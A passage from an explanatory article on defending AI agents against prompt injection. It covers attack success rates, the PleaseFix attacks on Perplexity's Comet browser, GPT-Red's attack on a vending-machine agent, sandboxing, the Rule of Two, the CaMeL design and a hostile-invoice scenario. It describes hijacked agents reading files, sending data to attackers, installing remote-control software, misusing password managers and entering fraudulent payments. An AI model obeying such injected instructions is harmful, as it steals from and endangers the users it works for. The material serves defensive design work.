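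Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports and pointed to the trust prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*. Their position has some logic, because developers often run a project's code while working on it, so trusting a malicious project already puts them in danger.

Weizman replied that an AI tool is unusable on a project the developer doesn't trust, "so everyone just hits ‘Trust’". In his view, the prompt gives users "zero protection".

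That is probably an exaggeration, since a careful developer might decline a project from a stranger, and there seem to be no published figures on how often people accept these prompts. But Weizman's main point is convincing. The prompt appears before the developer knows what the project contains, and it covers everything the tool might later do there. Someone who wants help reviewing unfamiliar code has to trust it before the review begins. A developer who agrees to let a tool work on a project also hasn't obviously agreed to let one of the project's files read the whole disk.

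### Why a low failure rate can still be too high

A spam filter that misses 1% of spam is useful, because each missed message does little harm and the user can delete it. But if a missed injection runs a program with the user's full rights, the attacker can steal passwords, change the assistant's settings and install a backdoor, and blocking the next 99 attempts doesn't undo this. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

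A defence that stops an attacker's first attempt may not stop a revised one. In the university study, researchers used a broader set of attacks to train models to check whether each action served the user's request. After this training, ready-made injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time in ordinary test tasks. When attackers could revise their text about 250 times, they succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 especially weak cases.

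An attacker who wants to target a popular assistant can install a copy and practice on it, so the victim may never see the failed attempts. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office, and let GPT-Red practice on a simulated copy. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and canceling another customer's order.

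Combining defences helps most when they miss different attacks. If a content classifier and an action reviewer each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% will get past both, but the second defence adds nothing if it misses the same attacks as the first. Anthropic's decision to hide documents from the reviewer should make shared mistakes less likely, although an attack that uses a plausible-looking action might still get past both.

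Even a perfect test result leaves some doubt. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code with 72 injection scenarios, running each one ten times. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But the ten runs of each scenario repeated the same attack, so the test covered far fewer than 720 different attacks. If 4% of all such scenarios could defeat the defence, a test of 72 would still include none of them about one time in 20. The testers had also developed their attacks against an older Claude model, not against auto mode.

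### What the companies say these defenses can do

The defences have made attacks harder. On Anthropic's current browser test, 3.8% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 without extra safeguards, compared with 17.6% against Opus 4.5. With the content classifier and action reviewer, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

Willison describes another test, in which an email assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had written rules against obeying instructions in emails. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had got it to reveal a secret. Google also suspended the account because it received so many messages, so retrying against a live target has practical limits. Willison concludes that training has made injections much harder, but still advises against using an assistant where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

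Defences that stop simple attacks are valuable even if skilled attackers can get past them, because many criminals will copy an existing attack rather than spend days developing one. A newer or more capable model isn't always safer. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded less often against the smaller Sonnet 5 than against Opus 5.

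None of the three large American AI companies promises complete protection:

- **Anthropic** says auto mode reduces risk for most users but "does not eliminate risk". It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This fits awkwardly with its finding that people miss most dangerous commands, although they may be more careful with a rare, important decision than with a routine prompt.
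- **Google** acknowledges that "no detector catches every injection attempt" and designs each layer on the assumption that another might fail. It therefore also uses fixed rules outside the model to limit which web addresses Gemini can open.
- **OpenAI** wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully ‘solved’", as Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder added that the company was nevertheless optimistic about reducing the risk in practice by finding attacks and responding quickly.

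In March 2026, OpenAI went further and advised developers to design assistants so that a successful manipulation does little harm. It compared an assistant to a customer service employee who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, and the employee will sometimes believe them, so the company's payment system limits how much the employee can refund.

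## Limits enforced outside the model

AI assistants can have limits like the one on the customer service employee's refunds. The operating system, the network, an online service or the harness's code can block an action even if nobody notices that an attacker has fooled the model. These limits don't prevent injections, but they reduce what an attacker can achieve with one.

| Limit | What it stops in an attack like Zenity Labs' | What it leaves open |
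|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Access to the employee's own files | Connected online accounts, and programs that run under the assistant's account |
| Separate computer | The same, plus programs on the employee's computer | Connected online accounts, and other machines on the network |
| Sandbox | Scheduled tasks and remote-control programs on the computer itself | Actions through tools that run outside the sandbox |
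| List of permitted network addresses | Downloads from the attacker's server and theft of files to it | Theft through a permitted service, and deletion of files |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Actions the credential doesn't cover, and later use of a stolen copy | Misuse while the credential is valid |
| Settings the assistant can't write | The attacker's new chat connection | Anything the existing settings allow |

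### A fixed boundary in Perplexity's browser

In March 2026, Zenity Labs disclosed PleaseFix, a family of attacks on browsers with built-in AI agents. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* describes two attacks on Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Both could begin with a calendar invitation from the attacker.

In one attack, the user asked the agent to do a routine task, such as accepting an invitation. The agent gave the expected answer, but it also opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker. Zenity Labs called this zero-click. It was an incidental attack, since the user had to give the agent a task that involved the invitation.

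Perplexity fixed the problem before the disclosure. Comet now blocks its agent from local file addresses, which browsers use to open files on the computer, regardless of the prompt. An attacker can still put an instruction in the invitation, and the model may still accept it, but the browser will not open the file.

This boundary restricts users little, because most browsing tasks don't require the agent to open local files by address. It is also easy to test, though it has to cover every form of address that can lead to a local file.

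The file rule does not stop the other attack, in which the agent misused a password manager the user had let it use. The attacker could steal individual passwords or take over the user's account without breaking the password manager. Completely blocking the agent from using the password manager would stop this attack, but it would also remove a feature people use to log in to websites.

### Separate accounts, machines and sandboxes

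An operating system normally stops one user from reading another user's private files. If OpenClaw runs under its own account without administrator rights, a hijacked assistant can't open the employee's documents, however the attacker words the instruction. In Zenity Labs' attack, a separate account would have protected the files on the employee's desktop, but the remote-control program could still have run under that account and connected to the attacker's server.

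A separate computer gives stronger protection, because the attacker's program never runs on the machine with the employee's files and saved passwords. OpenClaw's May guide recommends running a team's shared assistant on a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with its own browser profile and online accounts. It advises against signing the assistant in to anyone's personal Apple account, Google account or password manager.

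That advice is hard to follow for a personal assistant, since many people want one to manage their mail and calendar. Running the assistant on a separate computer protects their laptop, but the assistant still has access to their mailbox.

A sandbox, such as the optional one in Claude Code, can limit the assistant's commands without a second computer. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the user chooses which files and network domains commands can reach, and that the operating system enforces these limits on each command and any program it starts. If an approval prompt shows only a harmless-looking command that starts a script, the sandbox still limits what the script can reach.

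Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes another tool, nono, which limits the whole agent process from the moment it starts. The kernel, the central part of the operating system, enforces the limits, so the model can't override them. The tool is for agents on a developer's own machine rather than long-running remote ones.

OpenClaw's sandbox covers only part of the assistant. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the tools that run commands and handle files run in a container, an isolated environment with its own file system. The gateway, OpenClaw's central process for messages and connections, stays outside. By default, the container has no network access and read-only system files, and the tools work in a separate folder instead of the assistant's real workspace.

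With these defaults, the later stages of Zenity Labs' attack, including the download of the remote-control program, would probably have failed. But the sandbox alone might not have stopped the Telegram connection, which was a gateway setting. In early 2026 the assistant could change such settings through a tool outside the container.

Users can also weaken the sandbox to make the assistant more useful. They may turn on network access because the assistant can't install packages without it. They can give the assistant access to folders on their computer, although OpenClaw blocks several that often contain login keys. If they let it write to its real workspace, an injection can again plant instructions for later sessions.

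One of OpenClaw's sandbox modes covers every session except the assistant's main one. This protects the computer against requests from group chats, but in some setups the user's own messages go to the main session. If the user asks for a summary of a hostile email in that session, any commands the email triggers run outside the sandbox.

OpenClaw's developers call their sandbox "not a perfect security boundary". A container shares the computer's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is usually harder to escape.

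### Permitted addresses and narrow credentials

A list of permitted network addresses works best if the operating system or the network enforces it. If only the assistant's web tool checks the list, a command the assistant runs can bypass it by opening its own connection.

In HiddenLayer's attack, an enforced list of approved sites that excluded the attacker's server would have blocked the script download. Even if the script had arrived another way, the list would have stopped the assistant from fetching new instructions from that server or sending the user's keys there. But EchoLeak got data out despite such a list, because one of the approved sites could fetch content from elsewhere. Similarly, an assistant that can email any recipient can send stolen data to an attacker through a permitted mail server.

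Credentials can limit what the assistant may do on a service. For example, an assistant that copies receipts from one mail folder into a spreadsheet only needs a credential to read that folder and write to that spreadsheet. It can't use that credential to delete mail or open other documents. If the credential expires after an hour, a stolen copy is useless the next day. However, a hijacked assistant that receives a new credential every hour can keep misusing its access.

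Developers can also keep the credential where the assistant can't read it. A proxy, a program between the assistant and the service, can add the credential to each permitted request. An attacker can then misuse it through the assistant but can't copy it for use elsewhere. OpenClaw offers partial protection of this kind, because sandboxed commands don't inherit the user's environment variables, where programs often keep credentials. But its November threat model still lists encryption of stored tokens as future work.

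### How OpenClaw's safeguards have changed

By November 2026, OpenClaw had more safeguards than at the start of the year, but most of the important defaults were the same.

| Safeguard | Early 2026 | Later 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off by default | Off by default |
| Approval for commands on the user's computer | Off by default | Off by default, with more options |
| Assistant's access to its own settings | Could change them | Can read but not change them through its settings tool |
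| Integrity checks on the configuration | Recommended | Planned, medium-term |
| Permitted addresses for the web-fetching tool | No list | Planned, short-term |
| Sandbox for add-on skills | None | Planned, highest priority |

The clearest improvement is that the settings tool no longer has an action for writing to the configuration, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*. This removes the most direct way for an injection to add an attacker's chat connection.

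A command that runs under the user's account may still be able to edit the settings directly, since OpenClaw relies on file permissions, which offer little protection if the assistant's commands have the same rights as the file's owner. An integrity check could compare the configuration with an approved version and block unexpected changes from loading. Until the developers add such a check, the limit on changing settings is much stronger if commands run in a sandbox or under another account.

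The assistant can still create scheduled jobs that keep running after a task ends. The May guide recommends turning off the scheduling and settings tools for any assistant that handles untrusted content.

OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes five options for handling commands on the user's computer. OpenClaw can refuse every command, run only those on a list, ask a person about commands not on the list, have a second model review those commands, or run everything. The default is still to run everything without asking, according to *Exec approvals*.

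Refusing every command is a firm limit, but it makes the assistant much less useful. A list of permitted commands is a compromise, but it is hard to write well. A program such as Python can run almost any code, so permitting it without further checks nearly removes the limit. OpenClaw rates the remaining risk of a disguised command getting past the approval rules as high. Asking a person or a second model to approve commands brings back the problem of recognizing an attack.

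When a user requires approval, OpenClaw ties each approval to a specific command, folder and program. It checks the program again before launch and, if it can identify the script to be run, blocks the script if it has changed since the approval. If OpenClaw needs approval and can't reach anyone, it refuses by default.

Some assistants can also operate the mouse and keyboard, so a hijacked one might approve its own request. On a Mac, OpenClaw keeps its approval windows out of the assistant's screenshots and blocks the assistant's native mouse and keyboard control while a request is open. Other automation software on the same computer could still get around this. The developers therefore advise users not to combine approval prompts with unrestricted computer control for a model they don't trust.

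### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Users and developers also need to know which permissions are dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, all together. To steal data through an injection, an attacker needs the untrusted content to deliver an instruction, the private data to steal and the external communication to send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the model follows every instruction it reads.

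How data gets out isn't always obvious. In EchoLeak, it was through an image in Copilot's reply. A single tool can also provide the entire combination, as in Willison's example of a GitHub connector that could read public reports from strangers, access private code and publish changes.

The trifecta rule covers only data theft. It doesn't cover an attacker who gets an assistant with system access to delete files, because that doesn't require sending anything out.

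Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers this case. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check.

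Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads a spam message containing an instruction to forward the user's private mail. The developer could let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, which removes its exposure to untrusted input (A), or run it in a test environment without real data, which removes its access to private data (B). The developer could also restrict its ability to communicate externally (C) by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

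An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For instance, it could search the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This is safe only if the loss is permanent, because otherwise an instruction from the web could take effect once communication is restored.

The rule is harder to apply to an assistant that runs commands on a laptop. Permission to run commands usually includes access to the user's files, so an assistant with C usually has B too. A developer who wants to remove B needs to run the assistant in a sandbox or on a separate machine.

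Memory can also carry untrusted text from one session to another. An assistant might save a note from a hostile web page and then start a new session with access to private data. Even if the new session doesn't open any outside content, it still loads text that a stranger influenced. Palo Alto Networks criticized OpenClaw for storing web content and the user's commands in the same way, without trust levels. To follow the Rule of Two across sessions, an assistant would have to treat such notes as untrustworthy input or keep them separate, as Ma and colleagues did in *ZoneClaw*.

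Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example if a user confirms a warning without thinking. It also expects some popular uses to fit the rule poorly, such as background tasks where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. An assistant that checks the inbox every half hour is performing this kind of task.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

The Rule of Two limits what an agent can do as a whole, while CaMeL divides the agent into parts with different powers. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published the CaMeL design in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

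Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no outside content. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and document name, fetches the document and sends it.
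2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. The planning model doesn't see the contents of the notes.
3. When the program has to extract information from the notes, the interpreter gives them to a second model without any tools. This model must return its answer in a fixed format, such as an email address and a file name.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. If the program combines several values, the result carries the restrictions of all of them.
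5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against security rules. A rule might allow the assistant to send a document only to people who already have access to it. If a call breaks a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

An attacker who can edit the notes might add an instruction to install a program. The second model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for installing programs, and the plan contains no such step.

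The attacker could also replace Bob's address in the notes with their own. The plan would still send a document to the address in the notes. Willison's 2023 design used two separate models but didn't track in detail where data came from, so it could have sent the document to the attacker. CaMeL blocks the message or asks the user, because the attacker isn't among the people who may see the document.

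#### What CaMeL costs

In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. CaMeL used a little under three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) on a typical task, which makes the assistant more expensive and probably slower.

Recent models already resist nearly all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, so that benchmark can't show how much protection CaMeL would add to these models. Unlike a content classifier, which might miss an injected instruction with unusual wording, CaMeL doesn't have to recognize an attack. It prevents injected instructions from adding steps to the plan, however they are worded.

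The guarantee depends on the security rules, which someone has to write for each tool. Loose rules may let data out, while strict ones may interrupt users so often that they stop reading the prompts. The interpreter can also leak a little information indirectly, for instance if the number of web requests depends on a private value.

CaMeL is also less suitable when the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in a document. If a programmer asks it to carry out the setup steps on a web page, the planning model doesn't have enough information to write those steps in advance. The second model can still return false information, so a summary of a hostile email may be wrong even though every tool call follows the rules.

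#### Later designs

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., June 2025) collects six related designs. All six are meant to prevent untrusted text from triggering a harmful action after an agent has read it. In the simplest design, the model chooses from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results.

FIDES, also published in 2025 by Microsoft researchers, is more flexible. Like CaMeL, it tracks how trustworthy and how confidential each piece of data is, but it lets the planning model continue to choose tools during the task. FIDES can hide untrusted results in variables so that they don't influence the model's choices.

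Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect this way, because the next click often depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, from January 2026, Hanna Foerster and colleagues had a planning model write a complete plan with alternative branches before the agent saw the screen. The system retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add new steps, but could sometimes steer the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan by changing what was on the screen.

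These designs mostly help developers who control the whole assistant. Willison pointed out in June 2025 that they don't help users who combine tools from different sources. Someone who adds a mail connector and a command tool to an ordinary assistant doesn't get a separate planning model or a way to track where data came from.

### Three security-oriented assistants

NemoClaw, ZeroClaw and SeClaw put their main protections in different places.

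Nvidia's NemoClaw runs the whole OpenClaw assistant inside OpenShell, Nvidia's sandbox. OpenClaw can also use OpenShell for its tools alone. OpenShell limits which files the assistant can reach and blocks connections to addresses that its policy doesn't permit. Requests to the language model pass through a component outside the sandbox, which can hold the access keys.

Enforcing limits outside the model protects the computer better than it protects the assistant's memory, which the assistant can still write to. That could explain why attackers in RedClaw-Bench planted material in NemoClaw nearly as often as in OpenClaw.

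ZeroClaw is a separate assistant, written in the programming language Rust. It enforces more of its limits in the harness, including a list of permitted commands, restricted access to files outside its workspace and approval for riskier actions. Rust prevents many memory errors of the kind FORCEDENTRY exploited, but it doesn't affect whether a model follows an instruction in an email.

SeClaw appears to combine a container with checks inside the agent loop, some of which test whether tool calls fit the planned task. These checks could stop a harmful action that a sandbox would allow, such as sending an email to the wrong person. They could also interrupt legitimate work when a task changes direction, which might contribute to SeClaw's low completion rate.

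### One hostile invoice in three setups

Suppose a small company uses an assistant to read invoices from its inbox and enter payments in its accounting system. The company has ordered paper for $4,800. An attacker sends an $8,400 invoice in the supplier's name that lists a new bank account. The document also contains an instruction for the assistant to install a program to verify the invoice.

#### One agent with full access

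In this setup, a single OpenClaw agent starts when the email arrives. It can run commands on the office computer, read and send mail, and use the accounting system. OpenClaw can give each incoming email its own session, but this doesn't reduce the agent's permissions.

If the model follows the line about the program, the attacker's software runs with the user's permissions, and the attacker may gain lasting control of the computer. If the model ignores that line, it might still enter the false amount and the new bank account, since invoices normally include an amount and account details. The company depends on the model's judgment and on any checks by the accounting system or the bank.

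#### The same agent in a sandbox

The company now moves the agent's command and file tools into a container that has no access to the network or the office computer's folders. The agent can no longer download the program. If the program arrives as an attachment, it may run inside the container, but it can't contact the attacker or read the office files.

The sandbox protects the computer, but the mail and accounting tools still work because the agent needs them for its job and they connect through the gateway. A hijacked agent could still forward old invoices to the attacker, enter the $8,400 payment, or save the new bank account for all future payments to the supplier.

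Two controls that don't depend on the sandbox would help here: a payment limit in the accounting system, and a credential that lets the agent draft payments but not approve them.

#### A reader without tools and a separate actor

In the third setup, a reader, which is a language model without tools, receives the email and fills in fixed fields for the supplier number, invoice number, order number, amount, currency and due date. Ordinary code checks that the amount is a number and that the supplier is on the company's list. A separate actor receives only these fields and enters the payment, using the bank account in the company's own records.

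The harness must also keep the two agents apart. By default, any OpenClaw agent with the messaging tool can contact any other, and the developers advise users to restrict this. Passing fixed fields between the agents is also safer than passing the summary that OpenClaw's guide suggests, because a summary could repeat the attacker's instruction.

The line about installing a program now reaches only the reader, which can't run anything. No field could carry the instruction to the actor. The new bank account doesn't get through either.

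The false amount gets through because $8,400 is a valid number. The attacker doesn't have to fool the reader, since the invoice lists that amount and the reader copies it correctly. A hijacked reader could do other damage, such as choosing the wrong supplier or changing an invoice number so that an old bill looks new. The payment would still go to a supplier the company knows, which makes the fraud less useful to a stranger but no less useful to a dishonest supplier.

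The accounting system can catch the false amount by comparing the invoice with the order. It would find $4,800 and send the difference to a person. Bills without an order, such as electricity bills, need another check, like a spending limit for each supplier. A limit on single payments wouldn't be enough, because a dishonest supplier could send several smaller invoices.

This setup also creates more work for people. If a supplier really has changed banks, an employee has to confirm the new account, preferably by calling a number already on file. Invoices with credits, partial deliveries or questions may not fit the fields. Developers might want to add a notes field for these, but if the actor is also a language model, a stranger could use that field to send instructions to an agent that can make payments.
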